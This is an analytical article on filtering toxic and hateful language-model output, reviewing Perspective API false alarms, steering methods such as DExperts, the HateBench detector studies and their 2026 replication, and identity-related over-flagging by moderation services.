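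After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective still gave high toxicity scores were false alarms. False alarms make up a larger share of any detector's flags when violations become rare. Filtering with BERT had removed most of the toxic texts, but it would remove Perspective's false alarms only where BERT made the same mistakes.

Some of the false alarms are hard to explain. After both the training data and the output were filtered, the high-scoring texts included a description of a beer (0.90), an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95) and a review of music software called Idiot B+ (0.81). Texts that mentioned gay people were also common false alarms. The correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the ordinary model to 0.35 with the output filter, and to 0.17 with both the output filter and the strictest training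 filter.

The table therefore probably overestimates the remaining toxicity, at least of the kind Perspective can detect. An operator who kept tightening the filter until Perspective's figures reached zero might mostly be discarding acceptable text.

### A topic can disappear without affecting the loss

Researchers often check whether an intervention has damaged a language model by measuring its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each successive token of real text. Welbl and colleagues proved that loss can fail to reveal even extreme bias in an output filter.

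Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes a text x, and c(x) the probability that the filter accepts it. The filter rejects most flagged texts but accepts any text with a probability of at least ε, so that it can't reject samples forever. ε is the lowest chance that any single text has of passing, not the share of all texts that pass. If the system keeps sampling until the filter accepts something, it produces x with probability

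p(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average probability of acceptance over everything the model writes. Because c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, this probability is at least ε × p(x). The loss per token is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, divided by its length n in tokens. Filtering can therefore raise the loss per token by at most

−(1/n) ln ε

Suppose a biased filter flags every text that mentions female actors and lets each one pass only 5% of the time. With ε = 0.05 and n = 100, the loss rises by at most 0.03 per token. The loss of DeepMind's model was 2.40, so this is an increase of about 1%, even though the filter rejects 95% of the model's texts that mention female actors. The increase is small because the filter adds a fixed amount to the loss of each text, which is then averaged over 100 tokens.

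The study's own figures suggest that a small increase in loss can correspond to many rejected texts. The researchers calculated that a filter with a threshold of 0.01 and an ε of one in 100 million could raise the loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and ethnic groups by 0.21 to 0.30 per token, depending on the group. At that ε, rejecting a sentence raises its per-token loss by 18.4 divided by its length in tokens. If the sentences averaged 25 tokens, the classifier must have rejected roughly 30% to 40% of them, even though they came from an encyclopedia. An operator can avoid this problem by counting how many texts the filter rejects on each topic.

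### Steering the model word by word

A detector can also influence a text while the model is writing it. In Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the text is becoming toxic. The method then adjusts that state to lower the estimate before the model chooses its next token. When Welbl and colleagues applied PPLM to their ordinary model, the probability of toxicity was 0.76 on toxic prompts and 0.25 on non-toxic ones, much worse than with the output filter. PPLM is also slow, taking Gehman and colleagues 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds without it. By comparison, regeneration with K = 4 takes at most about four times as long as a single attempt, plus scoring time.

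They also tried the simplest way to control each word, forbidding the model from using any word on a list of slurs and profanities. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this lowered the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, while PPLM lowered it to 0.17.

DExperts works without a classifier. It uses two additional language models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. For each possible next token, it multiplies the original model's probability by

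(P⁺ / P⁻)^α

where P⁺ is the expert's probability for the token, P⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength. If the anti-expert considers a word twice as likely as the expert does and α is 2, the word's probability falls to a quarter of its original value, before the method rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested the method with a larger version of GPT-2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The probability of toxicity fell from 0.52 to 0.13. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 25 to 32, which suggests slightly less natural writing, although human raters found the text as fluent as before. Training the two additional models on only about 650 toxic comments' worth of text was enough to match the best earlier method, so a company with an unusual policy wouldn't need many labelled examples.

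How well steering works depends heavily on the model's settings. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compared several methods on 1,199 especially difficult prompts, with three continuations each and a temperature of only 0.1. DExperts lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 64% to 56%. RAD, which uses a reward model to score possible continuations, lowered it to 5% at its strongest setting, but perplexity rose from 4.1 to 7.2. The paper's own method, TIDE, repeatedly adjusts the numerical form of the prompt until the continuation's Perspective score falls below 0.5. It lowered the share to 0.3%, with a perplexity of 5.5. This is partly because Perspective also graded the texts, but TIDE still compared well when another classifier graded them. TIDE took about 9 seconds per text, versus about 1 second for RAD.

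Steering may succeed where regeneration keeps failing, because it can move a sentence away from an insult before it begins. But DExperts needs the model's probabilities for each token, and PPLM needs its internal state. Companies that rent a model through an API often can't get these, whereas an output filter needs only the finished text. The newspaper can also save the answers the filter rejects and read them to count the false alarms. Steering leaves no rejected answers to check, so its mistakes are much harder to find.

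## Do hate-speech detectors recognise hate written by a model?

Existing detectors recognise most hate written by a language model, at least when it is crude. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on text from six models, and the four best caught between 81% and 90% of the hateful texts. They also flagged many acceptable texts about groups such as women or immigrants. Some newer models refuse to write the hateful examples that such a test needs, so it is hard to tell how well the detectors would work on text from those models.

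### Why a detector trained on human comments might fail

Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the material it later judges. A hate-speech detector learns the features that separated hateful comments from acceptable ones in its training data, and some of those features may not work elsewhere. For example, if nearly every training comment that combined a swear word with the name of a religion was an attack on that religion, a detector could do well on that data by flagging the combination. It would then also flag a chatbot's response that used a swear word while praising a Buddhist temple.

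Two of the best-known training sets come from Jigsaw, Perspective's maker. One contains about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the other about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. A chatbot's answers are often much longer than these comments, so one hateful sentence can sit among many harmless ones. They also contain fewer spelling mistakes and less slang, and a model can express contempt in polite, grammatical sentences without slurs. Its vocabulary may include words that commenters rarely use. Swearing in a comment section often signals anger, but a model may swear only because the user asked for a casual tone.

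Some differences between machine and human writing could make machine-written hate easier to detect. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) converted texts into lists of numbers and measured the distances between them. The average distance was 0.30 between machine-written texts and 0.47 between human ones. If models write more uniformly than people do, a detector should have fewer unusual texts to classify.

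The size of the shift also depends on what the model writes. In *Unmasking the Imposters*, Tuck and Verma (2024) trained small open models on about 91,000 tweets and had them write new versions of human tweets. They also included GPT-4o for comparison. The human tweets averaged a vocabulary of 15.7 words, compared with 15.4 for models with safety training and 15.6 for "uncensored" versions. Some of the uncensored models were also nearly as toxic as the human writers. A detector trained on tweets may therefore work well on a bot that imitates them, while an assistant's long explanations are further from anything in the training data.

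### The HateBench test

Shen and colleagues took six short requests from earlier research on toxicity in ChatGPT. Three asked the model to say something good, positive or neutral about a group, and three asked for something toxic, harmful or negative. The requests covered 34 groups, including Buddhists, refugees and people with hearing impairments. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller open models. Each model received every request three times as written and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce what its rules forbid.

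This produced 11,016 answers, which three of the researchers labelled by hand. Two of them judged each answer, and the third settled any disagreement. Removing 3,178 refusals left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful and 4,197 acceptable. About 91% of the hateful texts came from jailbroken models.

Most of the detectors learned from social media posts or online comments. For Perspective, the researchers used the score for attacks on identity, not the toxicity score. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the study's precision and recall. The last column shows results on a separate set of human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

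| Detector | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Macro F1, machine text | Macro F1, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 80.8% | 89.2% | 8% | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 89.6% | 80.7% | 19% | 0.852 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 84.5% | 79.3% | 19% | 0.825 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 86.7% | 77.4% | 22% | 0.821 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 89.5% | 71.5% | 31% | 0.785 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 85.8% | 72.4% | 28% | 0.782 | 0.595 |
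| BERT-HateXplain | 81.4% | 70.4% | 30% | 0.755 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 76.0% | 69.1% | 29% | 0.730 | 0.543 |

Every detector did better on the machine-written text than on the human posts, the opposite of what distribution shift would suggest. Shen and colleagues offer an explanation similar to that of *Human Texts Are Outliers*. When they plotted the texts so that similar ones were close together, the human posts were more scattered.

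The test was probably also easier. A model asked to say something toxic about refugees usually writes an open insult, and one asked for something good writes a compliment. Real posts include sarcasm, half-finished arguments and replies that make sense only in context. Different people also labelled the two sets. To find out whether it matters if a person or a model wrote the text, researchers would need to give both the same requests and label all the results together.

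HateBench also provides little evidence about how text length affects detection. Its texts averaged 66 words, far shorter than many chatbot answers. A newspaper that wants to filter 500-word answers still has to test its detector on answers of that length.

### Why scores fell on GPT-4

The detectors did much worse on text from GPT-4, the most advanced of the six models. Perspective's macro F1 fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on GPT-4, and OpenAI's classifier fell from 0.905 to 0.658. Shen and colleagues concluded that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models and need continual updating.

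They gave two reasons. GPT-4's texts were harder to read, less predictable and more varied in vocabulary. Profanity was also more common in its non-hateful texts, appearing in 53% of them, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

The study's figures fit the swearing explanation much better. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's acceptable texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, so it wrongly flagged about 390 of GPT-4's 726 acceptable texts. Given those false alarms and GPT-4's 321 hateful texts, a macro F1 of 0.621 implies that Perspective caught about 98% of the hateful texts. The same calculation gives about 94% for GPT-3.5.

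Perspective therefore missed no more hate from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5. If unusual wording had hidden GPT-4's hate, recall would have dropped. Perspective's score fell because it wrongly flagged far more of GPT-4's acceptable texts. It flagged 18.5% of the acceptable texts from GPT-3.5, of which 17% contained profanity. For GPT-4, the figures were 53.7% flagged and 53% profane. The flagged texts may not be exactly the profane ones, but the close match suggests that profanity triggered many of the false flags.

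Much of the swearing probably came from the experiment's two jailbreaks, which both told the model to swear in every sentence. GPT-4 may have followed this instruction more faithfully than GPT-3.5, even when asked for a compliment. In one example, it praised women's ability to multitask with a swear word in almost every clause. The researchers labelled the text acceptable, but OpenAI's classifier flagged it. In normal use, GPT-4 would rarely give such an answer.

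The share of hateful texts also affected the scores. About 72% of GPT-3.5's texts were hateful, compared with 31% of GPT-4's. If GPT-4's texts had included the same share of hateful ones as GPT-3.5's, Perspective's macro F1 on them would have been about 0.75 instead of 0.621, assuming the same error rates.

TweetHate's score fell only from 0.840 to 0.824. It was trained on 13 collections of tweets, which may have taught it that people often swear without attacking anyone. An operator whose chatbot is allowed to swear could gain more by choosing a detector that tolerates profanity than by adjusting the threshold of one that doesn't.

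### How often would Perspective block acceptable answers?

Perspective wrongly flagged about 22% of the acceptable texts in HateBench. Its recall was 0.867, so it caught about 3,157 of the 3,641 hateful texts. Its precision was 0.774, so it flagged about 4,079 texts in total (3,157 / 0.774). The other 922 were among the 4,197 acceptable texts.

The rate would be much lower on ordinary traffic. Every text in HateBench is about an identity group, and about half of the acceptable ones came from jailbroken models instructed to swear. Most real answers are about topics such as recipes, homework or computer code, and contain nothing that should trigger a hate-speech detector.

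A filter can have a low false positive rate overall but a high one on some subjects. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers discuss an identity group, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of those answers but only 0.1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is about 0.3%, but two-thirds of the false positives come from the 2% of answers that discuss an identity group.

### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (September 2026). They reran the detectors on the original texts and generated a new set with the original six models and three more, GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-Instruct. Excluding refusals, the new set contained 10,953 texts.

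The replication's results on the original texts were close to those of the first study. TweetHate again came first, with an F1 score of 0.844, followed by OpenAI's older and newer classifiers at 0.838 each and Perspective at 0.819. Some of the small differences arise because the replication appears to give F1 for the hateful class alone. For example, LFTW had the same precision and recall in both studies, but its F1 score was 0.818 in the replication and 0.825 in the original. Perspective again did much worse on GPT-4's texts (0.613) than on GPT-3.5's (0.933). The detectors again did worse on human posts than on most of the models' texts.

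The new texts provide weaker evidence because there were too many for the researchers to label by hand, so GPT-5-mini labelled them. When the researchers tested it on the original texts, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. But it called 748 of the 4,197 acceptable texts (18%) hateful, about the same false positive rate as OpenAI's classifier had in the first study.

A detector that makes the same mistake as the labeller is scored as correct. On the new texts, OpenAI's newer classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.891, compared with 0.835 for Perspective and 0.824 for TweetHate. Becker and colleagues suspect that it did so well partly because OpenAI also made the labeller.

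The replication also found that the performance of some detectors depends heavily on the threshold. The F1 scores of Perspective and OpenAI's newer classifier dropped quickly on either side of the best threshold, while those of TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify changed little over a wide range. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain were the most sensitive to the threshold. The original paper hadn't stated its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues had to contact the original researchers and work backwards from the published data.

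The paper's own comparison used the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1 score on the texts in question. An operator can't do this for future answers, because nobody has labelled them yet, so these scores show roughly the best that each detector could achieve. A company that can label only a few hundred answers would be safer with a detector such as TweetHate, because a slightly wrong threshold would reduce the detector's performance only a little.

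The most striking false alarms involved texts about gay people. Becker and colleagues report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 of these texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of about 15%. One wrongly flagged text said that gay people are awesome and that the speaker was glad to be gay. The researchers did not find the problem when they analysed the original study's results, so they blame their own choice of thresholds.

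The exact numbers are doubtful. They add up to 595 flagged texts, but the new set lists only 314 texts about gay people and the original set 222. Either the count includes other material or it is wrong.

The original study shows signs of the same weakness. Perspective's F1 score on machine-written text was lowest for texts about gay people (0.667) and highest for texts about Christians (0.933). Shen and colleagues also replaced words one at a time in 1,000 texts to see which most influenced the scores. "Gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, OpenAI's classifier and TweetHate. Other research on identity terms has found similar false alarms.

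Both studies also found that people who deliberately disguise hateful text can get most of it past the detectors.

### Models that wrote no hate

Three of the nine models in the replication, GPT-4, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano, produced no hateful text. GPT-4 had written 321 hateful texts in the original study, but OpenAI had apparently since made it resistant to both jailbreaks. GPT-5-nano gave 315 acceptable answers and refused the other 1,521 requests. Since 306 of the requests were harmless and came without a jailbreak, it may have answered nearly all of those and refused almost everything else.

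Without hateful texts, researchers can't measure a detector's recall, because the calculation is zero divided by zero. The F1 score for hate doesn't help either, because a single false alarm makes it zero, however well the detector might recognise real hate. The useful measure in this case is the false positive rate.

The evidence does not show that newer models write hate that detectors fail to recognise, although Becker and colleagues write that detectors still perform significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5". The evidence for GPT-4 comes from the original study's texts, where detectors wrongly flagged acceptable text full of swearing. For GPT-5-nano, there was no hate to detect.

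A model that produced no hate in this test may still need a filter. Each model received 1,836 requests. If a model had a 0.16% chance of answering each request with hate, independently of the others, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing none in the test. At a rate of 0.16%, a million similar requests would produce about 1,600 hateful answers. The test also used only two jailbreaks, both already public, and a new one might succeed where they failed.

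Some newer models also write hate readily. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts and refused only six requests. A company that runs such a model has a much stronger reason to add an output filter, and it can easily generate enough hateful text to measure the filter's recall.

The hate that well-protected models still produce may be a kind that HateBench barely covers. A model that won't write an open insult might still produce a calm, civil argument that some group shouldn't have equal rights. Becker and colleagues cite later research in which many systems that detect explicit hate failed on such subtle hostile arguments. To test a filter on such text, evaluators could have a version of the model without safety training write it, although that version's style might differ from the original's.

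### The rise and closure of the Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026, so researchers will soon be unable to test it on new models. Many will miss it because it had become the standard measure of toxicity in AI research, though it was designed for news comments.

Jigsaw launched Perspective on 23 February 2017, when many news sites were closing their comment sections because they couldn't afford enough moderators. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which introduced the tool, cited a finding that almost a third of American internet users censored their own posts for fear of retribution. According to Engadget's *Alphabet fights toxic comments with machine learning* (2017), Perspective had learned from hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers had labelled toxic.

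Publishers could use the scores to help moderators sort comments or to give commenters feedback as they typed. According to *New York Times*, Google's account of an early customer, Perspective helped the newspaper triple the number of articles open to comments. When a score only sorts comments for a moderator, the moderator can correct its mistakes. Automatic filters and research benchmarks usually lack that check.

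Perspective spread far beyond newspapers, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues write that it succeeded with researchers because it was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and gave a simple score, and because Jigsaw published more about how it worked than most companies did about similar products. Once benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts relied on it, other researchers also had to use it to get comparable results.

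Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 evaluated Perspective, often as a baseline for other detectors, and 50 used it to study online discussions. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter their training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

Perspective was also a closed tool without version numbers. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change, but researchers couldn't keep using an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates but warned that scores could change without notice.

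This made some comparisons misleading. Researchers with a new method for making a model less toxic often scored their own texts with the current version of Perspective but copied the scores of older methods from published papers. Newer versions tended to give lower scores, so the new method could look better even if it wasn't. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts from a method called UDDIA a few months after its publication, the method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236.

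The same problem affected HELM, a public ranking of language models. In April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored texts of 37 models, and the share of texts rated toxic changed for 13 of them. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its output was the same.

Perspective may have been more stable since then. Its recall on the same texts was 87.3%, compared with 86.7% in the first HateBench study, though Becker and colleagues couldn't find out whether Jigsaw had updated it in between. It won't be possible to repeat such a check from January 2027.

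Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Some customers are already moving to general language models. Discourse, which makes forum software, has been contacting customers about the closure, and replies on its support forum recommend its AI moderation tools instead.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new detector with Perspective on those texts, but the archive won't cover anything a model writes in future. The team has asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled the data.

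They also warn researchers against becoming dependent on another company's tool in the same way. They criticise OpenAI's classifier, which is also free, because it is offered under a single name and the model behind that name may change. This is slightly overstated, since Becker and colleagues could select a dated version from September 2024. But OpenAI decides how long each version stays available, and it has already deprecated the older classifier that Shen and colleagues tested. Anyone who needs consistent scores for years is safer with an open detector such as TweetHate, because they can keep a copy and run it themselves.

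## Whose speech do these filters wrongly block?

Filters wrongly block text about some groups of people more often than other text. When researchers compared five moderation services in 2025, text about non-Christian religions was the only kind that all five flagged too often. Filters also make mistakes on slurs that Black and gay people have reclaimed for use among themselves. For most other groups, how often text is wrongly blocked depends on which filter a company has chosen.

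### Why identity words cause false alarms

People who write abuse online often name the group they are attacking, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in abusive comments. Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are abusive, and the word "gay" appears in 60 abusive comments and 40 acceptable ones. A comment containing the word is then 60% likely to be abusive, compared with 10% for all comments. A classifier trained on this data will tend to give a higher abuse score whenever the word appears, and "I'm gay" contains little else to lower the score.

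Dixon and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) that classifiers often flagged harmless statements containing certain identity words. Their test set repeats the same short phrases and changes only the identity word, so any difference in score must come from that word. Texts about gay people still caused many of Perspective's false alarms in the 2026 HateBench replication.

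The labels can also be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that features of African-American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of what they called white-aligned English. A labeller who doesn't know the dialect may mistake a joke between friends for an insult, and the classifier learns to treat the dialect itself as a sign of hate speech. Adding more examples won't help if labellers misread those too.

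The same shortcut makes classifiers miss real hate. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too many replies that argued against hate speech. But they missed too much hate expressed in coded language. For example, the claim that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin is racist but contains no slur and names no race.

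### Measuring suppressed speech

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured how unevenly filters make these mistakes. They define speech suppression as

false positive rate for texts about a group / false positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means a filter wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group twice as often as acceptable texts in general. For services that return scores, the researchers compared the median scores of acceptable texts instead.

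They tested one traditional service, Perspective, and four that they class as AI-focused: OpenAI's classifier, Llama Guard, Google Cloud's text moderation, and Claude with Anthropic's published moderation prompt. The nine groups were women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people.

The test included 543,859 short posts, mostly online comments that people had already labelled, and 23,722 generally longer texts, mostly film plots and television episode summaries. Labelling the longer texts by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers relied on age ratings. A plot counted as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13, TV-14 or milder. The table shows the group with the highest suppression for each service.

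| Service | Short posts | Suppression | Mainly film and TV plots | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-Christians | 2.19 | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people | 2.33 | Non-Christians | 2.35 |
| Claude | White people | 1.97 | Men | 2.96 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christians | 1.20 | Non-Christians | 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT people | 1.58 | Men | 1.22 |

A classifier with a higher ratio for a group can still wrongly flag fewer texts about that group. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of all the acceptable texts in the second set, so a ratio of 5.05 means it flagged roughly 15% of those about men. Claude's ratio for men was lower, but its overall rate was 8%, so it wrongly flagged about 25% of the same texts.

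The high figures for men may mostly reflect violence in the texts. The researchers found films about men partly through Wikipedia categories such as films about kings, which may feature battles. They read 50 of the texts in this set that OpenAI's classifier had wrongly flagged, and 29 were violent. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute such flags to identity alone. Google's figure for non-Christians is probably too high for a different reason. Its service also scores neutral topics, including religion, and the researchers used each text's highest score, so a harmless film about a mosque could count as flagged because it scored highly for religion.

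The finding about non-Christian religions is still fairly solid, because it holds in a regression that controls for the other groups, the length of the text and the type of dataset. The coefficients imply that texts about these religions had about three times the odds of a wrong flag with OpenAI's classifier, nearly four times with Claude and over five times with Llama Guard. Most services treated text about straight people no worse than other text.

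The reasons for wrong flags varied by group. Services were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about gay or straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. An operator that needs only a hate filter could avoid many of the wrong flags on text about disability by ignoring the self-harm score.

Some of the "wrong" flags on short posts are debatable. The researchers read 50 of these posts flagged by OpenAI's classifier and found that 42 concerned politics and 23 contained what they considered biased speech against a named group. The original labellers had accepted these posts, but other readers might think the filter was right. Text about a group is also not necessarily written by its members, and some of the suppressed speech was hostile to the group it discussed.

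### Reclaimed slurs

A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it among themselves to express pride or friendship. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. They recruited 21 annotators from the targeted communities, mainly through groups for AI researchers. For each post, the annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and then if the author did not.

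For each post, the researchers compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report the post. The table shows the average gap.

| Slur | Author imagined as a group member | Author imagined as an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to annotators' ratings of posts by outsiders than to their ratings of posts by Black authors. It scored all 100 of the posts with the word at 0.40 or higher. It also scored some posts unrelated to identity incorrectly. It rated a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the British slang term for them, 0.70 higher than the annotators did.

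The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on whether to report a group member's post, corrected for chance, was only 0.17 to 0.20 depending on the slur, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one of them thought of Beyoncé. Chance and colleagues conclude that hiring annotators from the affected community, a common remedy for biased labels, doesn't produce a single correct answer.

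Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same posts to test eight possible replacements for Perspective: four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's classifier). They compared each system's judgment of whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory with the annotators' majority vote. For systems that only return a safety verdict or a score, they counted a flag as "derogatory".

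The results were poor. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts was reclaimed. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's classifier did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. The result for OpenAI's classifier is doubtful, because the paper describes it both as returning scores and as writing explanations. Agreement with the majority vote, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and close to or below zero for the n-word.

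Chance and Chang see this as a failure that falls hardest on Black users, though they say they can't establish its cause. The labels may explain part of it. The annotators' agreement on whether a slur was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If people agree no better than chance, a majority vote among a handful of them is unreliable, and even a very good system might not match it. However, WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, which uncertain labels can't explain. Its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, so it may not suit isolated tweets.

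Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt raised F1 scores for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered them for Llama 3. The models that explained their answers repeated words from the definitions whichever verdict they gave. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy stated that reclaimed language was not a violation. But it gave lower average scores to derogatory posts (by 0.06) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13), so it would probably miss more real abuse.

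All these posts came from people. Welbl and colleagues, who ran DeepMind's test of an output filter, argued that a model has no identity, so it may be reasonable to judge its use of reclaimed slurs more strictly than a person's. This is convincing when a chatbot is simply answering a question, because it isn't a member of the group and so can't greet a Black user with the n-word in solidarity.

The argument is weaker when the model writes on somebody's behalf. If a lesbian comedian asks a chatbot to shorten her routine, the slurs in the result are her own, and a filter that removes them censors her. The argument doesn't apply to input filters, which check the user's own words, or to false alarms about ordinary words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which anyone may use.

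### When filters disagree

A company that switches filters to avoid one set of mistakes may only get a different set. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems. The systems were Perspective, the moderation classifiers of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some added a call for hostility or harm.

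Different systems gave the same sentences markedly different scores. According to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, the systems agreed more about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about those defined by education, interests or class. Mistral's classifier was the most likely to call a sentence hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured.

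Differences in policy could explain some of this, since OpenAI's hate category leaves out groups defined by their interests, but another company's rules may protect them. The systems also varied widely on statements about Christians, and policy is a less likely explanation there because definitions of hate speech normally include religion.

Guard models disagree too. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on about 300,000 sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Two filters that each flagged a random 5% of sentences would agree on 90.5% of all sentences, but their kappa would be zero. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard 3 agreed much less with both, with a kappa of 0.34 for MD-Judge and 0.30 for Qwen3Guard.

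Again, some of the disagreement comes from the filters' different rules. The researchers also ran four older filters, of the kind developers use to clean training data. Among the sentences that all four passed, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while MD-Judge mostly flagged what its developers call representation and toxicity.

The three guards shared some biases. Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and the other two showed similar gaps. All three also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

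These figures cover only sentences that at least one older filter had flagged, and some of those were probably flagged correctly, so the figures aren't false positive rates. This may explain the most extreme result, in which Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. One of the older filters, a list of sexual terms, had flagged 99% of the same sentences, so many of them may have come from pornographic sites.

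Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those the guards flagged. This figure doesn't show how often the guards would be wrong in a real chatbot, because the students were deciding whether to remove text from a collection, not whether a chatbot should produce it. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

### Which remedies work?

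Balancing the training data directly reduces the link between identity words and abuse. In the earlier example, adding 500 acceptable comments that contain "gay" would lower the abusive share of comments with that word to 10% (60 of 600), about the same as for other comments. OpenAI used a similar method, training its classifier on phrases with interchangeable identity words.

Proebsting and colleagues found that this partly worked. On Dixon's test phrases, the suppression ratio for OpenAI's classifier was close to zero for most groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. The figure for LGBT people represents only 79 wrong flags, about 1% of the acceptable phrases about them. But on real comments and plots, the same classifier had some of the highest ratios in the study. Balancing seems to work better for an isolated word than for the arguments and stories in which the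 word usually appears. It also can't correct wrong labels.

Separate thresholds for different groups are easy to set, but they can reduce protection for the people they are meant to help. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.7 catches 90% of attacks on Muslims but wrongly blocks 6% of acceptable texts about them, compared with 2% of other acceptable texts. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for texts that mention Muslims might reduce wrongful blocks from 6% to 2%, but also reduce the share of attacks caught from 90% to 75%. ShieldGemma's revised policy similarly lowered the scores of both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

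A separate threshold is easiest to justify when the same score corresponds to a different likelihood of hate in texts about different groups. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of hate in most texts but only a 30% chance in texts about Muslims, a single threshold is too strict for the latter. An operator can check for this difference with labelled examples. Setting thresholds by who is writing would be much more intrusive, because the system would have to guess each user's identity. Chance and colleagues oppose such guessing because it supports surveillance.

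Giving the classifier the full conversation should prevent some errors. The conversation may show that a slur comes from a song, or that the user is quoting an insult to answer it. But it can't prove who the user is, since anyone can claim to belong to a group. More text may also cause more false alarms. In Proebsting and colleagues' regression, every service except Llama Guard was harsher on longer acceptable texts, after accounting for the type of dataset. None of the studies in this section tested a filter with and without the conversation, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

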